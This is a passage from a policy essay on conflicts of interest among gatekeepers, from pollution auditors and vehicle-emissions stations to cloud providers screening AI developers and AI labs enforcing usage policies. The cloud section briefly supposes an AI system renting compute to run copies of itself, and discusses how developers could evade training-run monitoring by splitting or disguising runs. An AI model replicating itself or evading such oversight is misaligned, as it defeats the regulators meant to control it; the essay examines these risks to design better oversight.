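The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases, but it did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 50% over the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters good reason to clean up, but gave moderate polluters little reason to do so.

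### Which change did the work?

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. But reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and did not jump at the other plants. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients. Checking and accuracy pay therefore seem to have had effects of their own, although the researchers didn't randomise either comparison.

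Duflo and colleagues also argue that each change would have been weak alone. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money without doing better work. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would bring in work if plants still chose their auditors. If auditors were randomly assigned at the old price, that price wouldn't have covered the cost of a full audit.

Research on credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. We would expect this if payment biases ratings, though two agencies can also differ in their methods.

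### When a laxer rival is two blocks away

New York State licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to test cars' emissions. It sets the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station collects the same amount whether the car passes or fails. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It found that stations with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars.

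Each extra rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so one more rival would turn about one in every hundred failures into a pass. The first rival had about three times as large an effect.

Profits from repairs can explain the leniency, but the test fee can't. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. About 42% of all cars returned, so with a proportional fall of 11%, the station would lose about one returning customer for every 22 cars it failed. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit for the garage. If a typical customer spent that much, each failed test would cost the station about $50 a year in gross profit, well above the test fee.

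Failing a car can also bring in immediate repair work. But the owner can take the car elsewhere for a second test, and the state grants a one-year waiver to anyone whose car still fails after $450 of repairs. A strict station therefore risks losing years of profitable work to a more lenient one nearby.

Areas with many stations might have better-maintained cars, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby rivals at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Competition also didn't affect the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

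The strongest evidence involves code clearing, in which a mechanic erases the fault codes stored in a car's computer before the test. The car must then be driven for some time before the computer finishes repeating its self-checks. New York let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 take the test with two self-checks unfinished but allowed newer cars only one, which made code clearing harder for them. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. This evidence of fraud is indirect, because nobody retested the cars the way the colleges had remeasured pollution in Gujarat, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

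Newly opened stations responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised their pass rates by about 0.29 percentage points, roughly four times the effect on established stations. The new stations couldn't attract customers with a lower price, and 40% of them closed within a year.

Inspectors mostly earned hourly wages, and undercover investigations rarely found them taking bribes. The pressure to be lenient therefore seems to have come from the station's interest in keeping customers, whereas at UPS it came mainly from sales staff. In 2010 state officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits of the stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but leniency persisted.

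These results fit Gao and colleagues' finding that the number of reports banks filed was more closely linked to competition than to profit. But Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Passing a car that pollutes slightly too much probably provokes very little reaction.

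A state can keep drivers from switching to a laxer station by running the tests itself or licensing a single company. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 US states that used many private firms to inspect vehicles, 11 that ran their own stations and one that licensed a private monopoly. A monopoly has less reason to give drivers false passes, but also less reason to serve honest drivers quickly.

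### Compliance advisers paid by the firm

Companies also pay law and accounting firms to design their compliance programmes, investigate suspected wrongdoing and monitor them after they settle with prosecutors. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, argue that these advisers have much the same conflict as an auditor in Gujarat. The executives who hire them may not want anyone to stop a profitable breach of the rules, and don't want an investigation to implicate them. They use shareholders' money to buy what Eckstein and Shapira call "plausible deniability". The advisers hope to sell the company more services.

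Lawsuits against advisers rarely correct this, because the plaintiff usually has to show that the adviser acted in bad faith, and the evidence is in the company's internal documents. Shareholders have more reason to sue than executives, who fear what a trial would reveal about their own conduct, but only the executives can get the documents. Eckstein and Shapira propose giving shareholders better access. They also want prosecutors to stop rewarding companies for hiring outside experts unless those experts face a real threat of liability or at least have to disclose their work.

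Their case rests on legal analysis and incentives, without measurements like those from Gujarat. At TD Bank, three outside consultants reported faults in the monitoring, so a paid adviser doesn't always stay silent. But their reports went to managers who didn't want to spend money on the problem. If the regulator had chosen the consultants and received their reports directly, managers would have had a harder time assuring examiners that new monitoring scenarios were on the way.

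### Paying employees to report

An outside inspector may still miss what employees know. A back-office worker at TD Bank was certain that one customer was laundering money, and UPS drivers collected parcels from houses with cigarette signs outside. Spagnolo and Nyreröd argue in *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (2021) that governments should pay such employees for valuable information.

Laws against retaliation aren't enough, in their view, because an employer can wait a year or two and then dismiss the whistleblower for poor performance. Employers may also use contracts to discourage people from speaking. Danske Bank asked Howard Wilkinson, who had raised concerns there, to sign an agreement not to discuss what he knew "unless required by law".

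The United States has paid for information about fraud against the government since the False Claims Act of 1863. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed detailed rules for a newer programme covering money laundering and breaches of sanctions. A person whose tip led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collected. FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program for AML and Sanctions Violations* explains that the penalties must exceed $1 million. Latham & Watkins note that the Treasury Secretary chooses the percentage, based partly on how significant the information was. People can submit tips anonymously through a lawyer but must identify themselves before they are paid.

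If one employee's tip had led to FinCEN's case against TD Bank, the award on the $757 million payable to FinCEN would have been between $75.7 million and $227.1 million. A penalty the size of FedEx's $500,000 settlement would be too small to qualify for an award.

Such large sums seem less extravagant from the employee's point of view. Suppose a compliance analyst expects reporting to cost $1 million in lost earnings and sees a one in 20 chance of an award. On money alone, the tip is worth sending only if the award would be at least $20 million, which requires a $200 million penalty at the 10% minimum. If the analyst has strong documents and puts the chance at one in two, a $20 million penalty is enough.

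This is why Spagnolo and Nyreröd think small, capped rewards fail. In 2019, Britain's competition regulator complained that its £100,000 limit on rewards for tips about cartels was "far too low" and unlikely even to make up for losing a job. South Korea raised its own limit from $19,000 in 2002 to $2.8 million in 2012, after the early rewards brought in fewer reports than officials had hoped.

### Do rewards reduce wrongdoing?

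The strongest evidence that Spagnolo and Nyreröd cite comes from Leder-Luis, who studied four False Claims Act cases involving Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. He compared spending on the types of care in which whistleblowers had reported fraud with spending on similar care in which they hadn't. He estimated that the four cases saved more than $18 billion over five years by deterring further fraud, on average 6.7 times what the companies paid to settle. These were large, successful cases, so an ordinary tip is surely worth much less.

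Wiedman and Zhu found that a measure of aggressive accounting fell by about 11% after the US securities regulator, the SEC, introduced whistleblower rewards. It fell more at companies with weak internal reporting channels, where employees had more reason to go to the SEC. In Israel, tax receipts rose in industries prone to evasion after the government opened a hotline with rewards for tips, although it paid only two rewards in the first year. A large publicity campaign at the same time may have caused some of the increase.

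Spagnolo and Nyreröd also estimate that the SEC obtained about $60,500 in penalties for each tip it received and spent roughly $2,300 processing it. They correctly argue that the programme would cover its administrative costs even if the SEC would have won 90% of the money without whistleblowers, but this leaves out the awards. If only 10% of the penalties were extra, the gain would be about $6,050 per tip, and awards at 10% of all the penalties would use up all of it. The financial case therefore depends on whistleblowers revealing much that the authorities wouldn't have found, or on the prospect of a tip deterring other companies.

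None of these studies measured the effect of rewards on money laundering. When Spagnolo and Nyreröd were writing, the United States had only just introduced its reward programme for money laundering, and the law set no minimum award. They warned that the lack of a minimum could make the programme less effective.

### False reports and bypassed compliance teams

Spagnolo and Nyreröd say there is little evidence that large rewards in the US programmes tempt people to invent accusations, as critics fear. Lying to a court in a False Claims Act case can bring up to five years in prison, and a tip earns nothing unless it leads to a penalty. Many American lawyers take whistleblowers' cases in return for 20% to 40% of the award, so they have good reason to turn away clients with weak evidence.

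These safeguards work better against invented stories than against honest but useless tips. A weak tip takes little effort to send and might earn millions, so investigators could face the same excess of reports that Takáts predicted from banks. Unlike a bank that reports defensively, though, a tipster profits only if the suspicion proves right.

A more serious worry is that employees will go straight to the government instead of telling a compliance team that could fix the problem quickly. They might also wait for the wrongdoing to grow, since a larger penalty means a larger award. Spagnolo and Nyreröd answer that employees who wait risk somebody else reporting first, and that most agencies reduce awards for deliberate delay. They also cite figures showing that 83% of people who went to the SEC had first raised the matter inside their company. In a sample of False Claims Act cases, 113 of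 126 whistleblowers had done so.

The figures suggest that rewards haven't destroyed internal channels, but they can't show whether rewards have weakened them, because nobody knows how many of these people would have spoken up internally without a reward. FinCEN's proposal partly addresses this risk for the people best placed to fix a problem. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Increase Whistleblower Incentives* reports that people in certain compliance and fiduciary roles would have to wait 120 days, which should give the company time to act.

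Rewards may also make companies listen to their employees more carefully. Paul, Weiss' *Race to Report* points out that a company has more reason to confess to the Justice Department if it knows an employee may report it anyway. At TD Bank, where staff joked about the weak controls for years, this threat might have helped the compliance team more than another audit.

Some psychologists and economists have suggested that payment can weaken people's moral reasons for speaking up. Spagnolo and Nyreröd accept that experiments have found this effect for small rewards and minor offences, but they know of no sign of it in the large US programmes. A whistleblower can also refuse the money, as one Deutsche Bank employee did.

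### From inspectors to banks and carriers

Auditors in Gujarat sold plants only an audit, so the researchers could take away a plant's choice of auditor without disturbing the rest of its business. A government can't do the same with banks or parcel carriers, because it would have to assign depositors to TD Bank at random or pay UPS from a central fund to deliver people's parcels.

New York's testing stations are a closer comparison, because most of them do testing as a sideline that brings in repair work. The state had already fixed the testing fee, but the stations still had reason to please customers. Paying a bank for each customer it screened would help cover the cost of the check, but the bank would still lose the account if it refused the customer. The same would be true of a company that rents computers to AI developers.

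Repeat checks are easier to copy. An official can open a second sample of a shipper's parcels or switch on a few servers in a customer's warehouse, and compare the result with what the firm reported. A bank's decision that a customer isn't suspicious is harder to recheck, because no one may ever learn whether it was right. Test customers can at least show whether the bank asks for the right documents, as in Findley and colleagues' experiment with shell companies.

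Paying banks for accuracy would also require more care than paying auditors in Gujarat did. The auditors had little reason to exaggerate a plant's pollution, but a bank that loses money for each criminal it misses can protect itself by refusing innocent people, so the rechecks would have to cover refused customers as well as accepted ones.

Firms could also separate screening from sales. In a 2011 review that Spagnolo and Nyreröd also cite, the British regulator found that at more than a quarter of the banks it visited, the managers who looked after customers seemed too close to them to be objective. Banks rewarded many of these managers mainly for profit and new business, regardless of their record on money laundering. A regulator could require that the people who approve customers earn nothing from them, and could have outsiders recheck their decisions. But these employees would still work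 for a company that loses revenue when they refuse someone, and its executives would still set their budget, so the improvement would probably be smaller than in Gujarat.

A government can offer rewards without changing how firms earn their money, but rewards work only if someone inside has the incriminating facts. Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) notes that the American programme covers every company with duties under US sanctions, not just banks. But staff at an oil insurer usually don't see the price of a cargo, so they have little to reveal. A clerk at a trading house in Dubai may have the real invoice, and people outside the United States can claim awards. However, the award is a share of the penalties the government collects, so the clerk gets nothing if the trader is beyond American reach and the tip doesn't lead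 to a company that can be made to pay.

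## Cloud providers checking the AI developers who rent their computers

Unlike an oil insurer, a cloud company can use its own billing records to learn a good deal about the activity it is being asked to police. It charges customers by the chip and the hour, so it knows roughly how much computing each one has bought. Some researchers therefore want cloud companies to check, on the government's behalf, the developers that use their chips to train and run the most powerful AI models. The cloud companies would then be policing some of their largest customers, including developers in which they own shares.

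### Why a provider could stop a training run

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, for weeks or months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reported that the computing used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Most developers can't afford to build their own data centres, so they rent from a few companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A regulator of these providers would have far fewer companies to supervise than a bank regulator does.

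A provider also keeps control of the chips. It can see how much a customer is using them and cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter that has shipped a chip abroad can't take it back or decide what the buyer does with it. TD Bank took nearly four months on average to close an account, but cutting off a cloud customer is technically simple.

Egan and Heim thought this made cloud access a better tool than a complete ban on Chinese customers, which US lawmakers had proposed in 2023. They argued that a ban would cost American cloud companies business and encourage China to develop its own technology. If Chinese developers kept renting, American companies could watch for very large projects and stop only those.

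### The know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim borrowed their scheme from banking. The government would set a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer's chips perform. For customers above it, the provider would have to verify their identity, look for fraud, keep records, and report those that matched the government's high-risk profile. Officials could order the provider to refuse particular customers.

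The Commerce Department would need enough expert staff to run the scheme and regularly revise the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Other countries would need similar rules, or developers could rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each large customer was a real legal entity, partly so that an AI system acting on its own couldn't rent computers to run copies of itself.

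Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer checks in AI. Its support may be sincere, but a company with many compliance staff can absorb the cost more easily than a small competitor.

### What a provider can and can't see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further and gave providers four roles. Providers would protect AI models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify that customers' activities matched what they had told the government, and restrict access for customers that broke the rules. A provider could, for example, refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the authorities.

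How well this would work depends on what the provider can observe. Heim and colleagues' assessment, from 2024, was roughly as follows:

| Question about a large customer | Can the provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, with a rigorous check |
| Is it training a large model or running one for users? | Probably, from patterns in how the chips work and exchange data |
| How much computing has it used? | Yes, approximately |
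| What data is it training on? | Only by looking at the customer's data |
| Did it carry out a particular safety test? | Only by looking at its code or data |
| Is it running a model that the rules forbid? | Only by looking at its code or data |

The provider can estimate the amount of computing by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time the customer had them, and the share of that speed the chips typically reach. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 34% of that speed, 38,000 of them would perform about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 90 days, which was the threshold in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Heim and colleagues put the requirement at around 60,000 chips, but by either estimate very few customers could reach the threshold unnoticed.

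A developer could try to avoid the threshold by splitting the training equally among three providers, none of which would see a reportable run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also watch how fast a customer uses computing power, since a customer with 38,000 chips for one month could complete a reportable run in three. Regulators would also need reports in a standard form so they could add up the figures from different companies. Recognising a training run that the customer has disguised remains an open problem.

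A cloud provider can check its customers' claims much better than a ship insurer that has only a signed form. If a customer declares that it trained several small models, the provider can compare the declaration with its own measurements. But those measurements can't show whether a model is dangerous. Providers could therefore help enforce a rule that developers must notify the government before a large training run, but they would be little use in enforcing a ban on training with certain biological data.

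A technique called confidential computing might eventually narrow this gap. Some modern chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read. The chip can then produce a signed statement that, for example, the customer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, while keeping the code and data secret. As of 2024, developers had not fully tested these methods for checking AI work in real data centres.

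### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making some of these checks compulsory. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services would have had to run customer identification programmes to verify the identities of all their foreign customers and those customers' owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a very large model.

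Under the proposal, a provider's duty to report depended on what it knew. The proposal defined knowledge much as the export rules do, which gave providers less reason to avoid looking into their customers. It weakened that incentive further by requiring providers to identify every foreign customer, whether or not they suspected anything.

The proposal had two large gaps. The government could have ordered a provider to cut off foreign customers linked to malicious hacking, but as Heim and colleagues point out, it had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later. The identification scheme also excluded American customers, so Microsoft would have had to investigate a small company in Brazil but not OpenAI, its most important AI customer. Biden's order required US developers to report their own large training runs, but no provider had to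 check that they did.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The identification checks also rested on an order Trump signed in 2021, but the Commerce Department appears never to have finalized the proposal.

### The duties now in force

Export controls now require some providers to check their customers. For years, the US did not count renting out a chip as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

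The rule that introduced chip licences for Malaysia and four other countries, in force since 19 November 2026, also limits such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" works out at about 760 H100s. By the earlier arithmetic, that many chips would take about 12 years to reach Biden's threshold, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

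The duty affects data centres as well as chip sellers. A data centre that bought its chips to serve local customers may need a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese-owned company, so the operator has to track who ultimately owns its customers. A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". Like the cap on TD Bank's assets, such restrictions threaten the company's growth, because a cloud business that can't buy new chips soon falls behind its competitors.

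BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop foreign companies using data centres in third countries to get around the export controls. Because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, it seems to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips that have never left the United States.

BIS has also asked companies in China to do some of the screening. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS can license certain advanced chips for sale to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. American officials will find it much harder to inspect a recipient in China than a cloud company in Virginia.

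A bill in Congress would go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still awaiting a Senate vote in late July. The bill would give BIS clear authority over remote access but leave the agency to decide which chips and customers to restrict. It covers access that someone knew about or negligently failed to notice. Cloud companies know that customers use their chips remotely, so the bill's effect on them would depend heavily on how BIS treated honest mistakes about who those customers were. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

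A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of providers. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, who introduced it with John Moolenaar in June 2026, said America's adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. That could help providers that want to report a customer, but others could stay silent to keep the business.

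In the European Union, the AI Act places its duties mainly on the companies that develop, supply and use AI systems. Separate rules require larger data centres to report their energy use. Neither requires a cloud company to find out what its customers are training. So in both the United States and the EU, providers have no general duty to check whether an AI developer is following safety rules.

### How much of the order book comes from two labs

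Cloud companies tell investors how much their customers have contracted to pay. These figures give some idea of what a provider would risk by confronting OpenAI or Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. The figures below come from company results for the last months of 2025, except for Oracle's contract with OpenAI, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported, and Google's stake in Anthropic, which court filings revealed. The contracts have grown since.

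| Provider | Contracted future revenue | Known share from OpenAI or Anthropic | Stake in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625 billion | About 45% from OpenAI | About 27% of OpenAI |
| Oracle | $523 billion | Up to 57%, if the total includes all of a $300 billion OpenAI contract | None known |
| Amazon | $244 billion | Up to 16% from a $38 billion OpenAI contract; Anthropic's share not published | $8 billion invested in Anthropic |
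| Google Cloud | $240 billion | Not published; Anthropic's contract is worth tens of billions | About 14% of Anthropic |

In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which expanded its contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon now invests in both labs and sells them computing.

In one respect, the order book overstates how much the provider depends on the lab. The contracts run for years, so OpenAI's share of Microsoft's current revenue is much smaller than 45%, and a lab that runs short of money may never pay in full. But the provider builds data centres in advance to fulfil these contracts, often with borrowed money, and would still have to pay for them if the lab left.

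By contrast, a small Chinese-owned customer that rented 800 H100s, just over the new American threshold, would pay about $14 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. That is about 0.002% of Microsoft's order book, and Microsoft could probably rent the chips to somebody else. The possible penalty from BIS would therefore tempt Microsoft to refuse any foreign customer whose ownership was unclear, even an innocent one.

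OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft came to about $281 billion. If 20% of that were profit, Microsoft would earn about $56 billion. In the break-even model, even a penalty as large as TD Bank's $3.1 billion wouldn't make it worthwhile for Microsoft to lose OpenAI's business, because the penalty would be only about 6% of that profit. Microsoft also valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025, so a dispute that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost Microsoft another $13.5 billion.

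A provider can usually enforce a safety rule without losing the customer, though. Suppose the law required Microsoft to suspend a run on 38,000 chips for two weeks while officials checked the developer's paperwork. At $2 an hour per chip, Microsoft would lose about $26 million in revenue, which a fine of a few hundred million dollars for refusing could easily exceed. Heim and colleagues list several such intermediate steps, including reducing a customer's computing power or stopping one project. A provider might still worry that the lab would place its next contract elsewhere, but it could more easily blame the law for a short compulsory pause than for its own decision to end the contract.

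The labs also depend on their providers, since nobody else has hundreds of thousands of spare chips, and this should give a provider some of the power that Van Loo saw in his enforcer-firms. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each been spreading their work among more companies. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports that Anthropic signed a $45 billion agreement with Nscale, a smaller provider, in August 2026. A lab with many suppliers depends less on any one of them, and each supplier sees less of what the lab is doing.

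Smaller providers may also depend more on a single lab. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* describes a contract worth nearly three times the roughly $4 billion that Akamai earned in 2024. Smaller providers can be just as dependent on foreign customers whose loss would barely affect Microsoft. Alibaba was the main customer of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying, so refusing Chinese business would have cost Megaspeed most of its income.

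### Labs that own their data centres

Google and Meta train AI models in their own data centres, so they are both the provider and the customer. Heim and colleagues argue that the same rules should apply to such companies, which shouldn't be able to avoid them by calling their computing "internal". Otherwise the rules would put labs that rent computers at a disadvantage to those rich enough to build their own data centres.

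But an internal check would lack the one advantage of a gatekeeper, being a separate company. Google's cloud staff would report on Google's AI researchers to executives responsible for both. Supermicro's compliance team had trouble stopping shipments that a senior colleague wanted, and a cloud team that tried to delay its own company's flagship model would probably have more trouble.

The government would have to rely more on direct reporting by such companies. Biden's order required owners of very large groups of linked chips to disclose where the chips were. But the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, and 38,000 could complete a reportable training run in three months. A company could therefore have trained a model covered by the order in a data centre below the threshold.

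### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Large cloud companies rarely cut off a powerful customer over how it uses their computers. Microsoft did in September 2025, when it withdrew some services from a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. It acted under its own terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and no government had told it to do so.

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In response, Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Employees were already protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military, and it dismissed several who occupied an executive's office that month.

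On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company had examined its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, but not the unit's stored files, because it had promised customers privacy. The records showed how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself.

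The information available to Microsoft closely matches Heim and colleagues' assessment. Microsoft knew who the customer was, how much storage it used and which kinds of service it bought, but not what was in the files. In May 2025, before the *Guardian*'s report, Microsoft announced that an earlier review had found no evidence that its technology was being used to harm people in Gaza. Its billing records became persuasive only after someone outside the company explained what the storage was for. Poor visibility was therefore an obstacle, although Microsoft could have asked more about why a military intelligence agency needed so much space.

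Microsoft seems to have given up little money. It disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions but kept providing Israel with other services, including cybersecurity. It hasn't published what the subscriptions were worth, but the *Guardian* had earlier reported deals with the Israeli military worth at least $10 million, which Microsoft earns in about 20 minutes. Leaving the subscriptions active might have cost it more, through further protests and damage to its reputation. The case is good evidence that a provider can withdraw specific services without ending the relationship, but weak evidence that it would do the same to a customer that made up 45% of its order book.

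Cutting off the services may not have stopped the surveillance either. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon instead.

### Who would check the provider

If providers have reason to protect their largest customers, a government needs a way to check the providers too. In a discussion of security rules, Heim and colleagues suggest requiring a provider to have a charter or registration to operate, as a bank does, or a licence to acquire advanced AI chips, which it could lose if it neglected its duties. Losing access to chips would hurt a provider far more than most fines, so officials might hesitate to threaten this against a company that hospitals, banks and the armed forces also depend on.

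Heim and colleagues suggest that providers may need only spot checks to verify their customers' less risky work, but may need continuous monitoring for riskier projects. A regulator could also spot-check the providers. Computing records are well suited to rechecking, as the pollution readings in Gujarat were. An inspector could compare the usage a provider reported with the electricity its chips consumed or the data passing between them. These measurements are rough, and power use doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work a chip does, but a provider would find it hard to hide a three-month training run on tens of thousands of chips.

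Confidential computing could also reduce the conflict, because the chip's signed statement can go directly to the regulator. The provider would then have no chance to overlook a bad result from a valued customer. This would work only for facts specified in advance, such as whether the developer ran a named test.

None of these measures would change who pays the provider. A government could forbid compute providers to own shares in the labs they check, or require the staff who approve customers to report to someone outside the sales department. The ban on ownership would remove part of Microsoft's conflict of interest but leave the $281 billion of contracts. It would also disrupt how the industry pays for its growth, since providers have invested in labs that then spend heavily on renting computers from them.

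### Privacy and competition

The January 2024 proposal drew criticism because it covered every foreign customer, even someone renting one small server. An advisory committee of telecommunications companies had already warned that such a broad scheme would damage privacy and American sales but do little against hackers, who can use stolen identities. Heim and colleagues answer that a scheme limited to frontier AI would affect only a few large companies, and that European privacy law mainly protects individuals. Their answer is convincing for a threshold of 38,000 chips, but less so for one of 760, which would cover universities and ordinary businesses.

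Large customers still have secrets to protect. Google and Amazon develop AI models that compete with those of the labs they supply. A provider that studied a rival's training run closely enough to satisfy a regulator might learn when the next model was coming and how much computing power it had used. Providers already have some of this information for billing, but a legal duty would give them a reason to collect more and keep it longer. Sending sensitive details only to the government would reduce this risk, as would strictly limiting which of the provider's employees could see them.

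To catch developers who split their work among several providers, the providers might have to tell one another about their customers, and competitors that exchange such information can breach antitrust law. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers could safely share. If providers instead reported separately to the Commerce Department, officials could combine the figures without Amazon learning about Google's customers.

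Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be small, because the rules would cover only providers that can support projects costing tens of millions of dollars or more. But the number of such providers has grown as AI companies look for more chips. A company like Nscale would need much of the same monitoring equipment and staff as Microsoft, with less revenue to pay for them. Foreign governments may also prefer a local provider to an American one that reports on its customers to the US government. Heim and colleagues regard agreement among several countries as essential, because a developer refused in one could otherwise move its training to another.

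## AI labs policing the users who pay them

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models for planning violence, writing malicious software and much else, and they close the accounts of people who do. The labs also set rules for their own conduct, such as how to test a new model or when to delay training one, but enforcing those rules doesn't involve policing customers. Enforcement against users is closer to what governments asked of TD Bank and UPS, except that the labs wrote most of the rules.

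An AI lab can seldom argue, as UPS did, that it couldn't see what its customers were sending, because its software can read what users type and what the model answers. People who reach the model through another company's app may be harder to identify.

### How user enforcement works

A lab's usage policy lists forbidden uses. Software called a classifier scores requests, and often the model's answers, for signs of those uses. Depending on the score, the lab can block the answer or send the conversation to an employee, who may warn the user or close the account. In the worst cases, the lab may tell the authorities. Before giving access to sensitive abilities, such as finding security holes in software, a lab may ask for proof of identity and a legitimate purpose.

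Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). The number of people banned was probably much lower, because one spammer can open thousands of accounts.

Most of these bans can't have cost the labs much. A standard ChatGPT subscription is about $20 a month, so banning a subscriber loses roughly $240 a year. The revenue conflict is larger when a lab decides how strict its classifiers should be, since that affects every customer. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year, and a stricter setting blocks enough innocent requests to drive 1% of its business to competitors. That setting would cost $100 million a year, probably far more than the people it was meant to stop ever paid. Managers could therefore prefer a lax setting without deciding to keep any particular dangerous user, much as TD's managers limited alerts without deciding to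 keep any particular launderer.

Labs also have good reasons to be strict. Victims can sue them, a scandal can frighten off business customers, and hackers can use a model to attack the lab's own systems.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but these mostly concern how a lab manages the risks of its models and include few rules about which users it must refuse or report.

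| What a lab does | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | The EU AI Act requires developers to document it but largely leaves the contents to them |
| Classifiers and account reviews | The EU requires developers of the most capable models to reduce large-scale risks, which can include misuse. California requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it. Neither prescribes particular filters |
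| Bans and identity checks | Mostly voluntary, though sanctions laws forbid serving certain people |
| Help for users who mention suicide | California and New York require companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure |
| Reports of child sexual abuse material | US federal law requires them once a company knows about the material |
| Reports of planned violence | No general duty on labs in California or New York. An EU rule for companies that host users' content may cover some chatbots |

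New York's law on the most advanced models resembles California's and is due to take effect in January 2027. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a user's plan to shoot several people falls well below it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but argues that transparency is no longer enough.

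The law doesn't oblige anyone to search for child abuse material, so in the break-even model a company does best by not looking. Yet according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Reputation, and perhaps employees' disgust, can evidently outweigh the legal advantage of not looking, at least for a crime that almost nobody defends and that software can often recognise cheaply.

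### Anthropic turns away Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic has never officially offered its models in China, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere until Anthropic stopped this in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes organisations, wherever they operate, if companies based in China or another unsupported region control them through ownership. This includes any organisation in which those companies own more than 50%, directly or indirectly.

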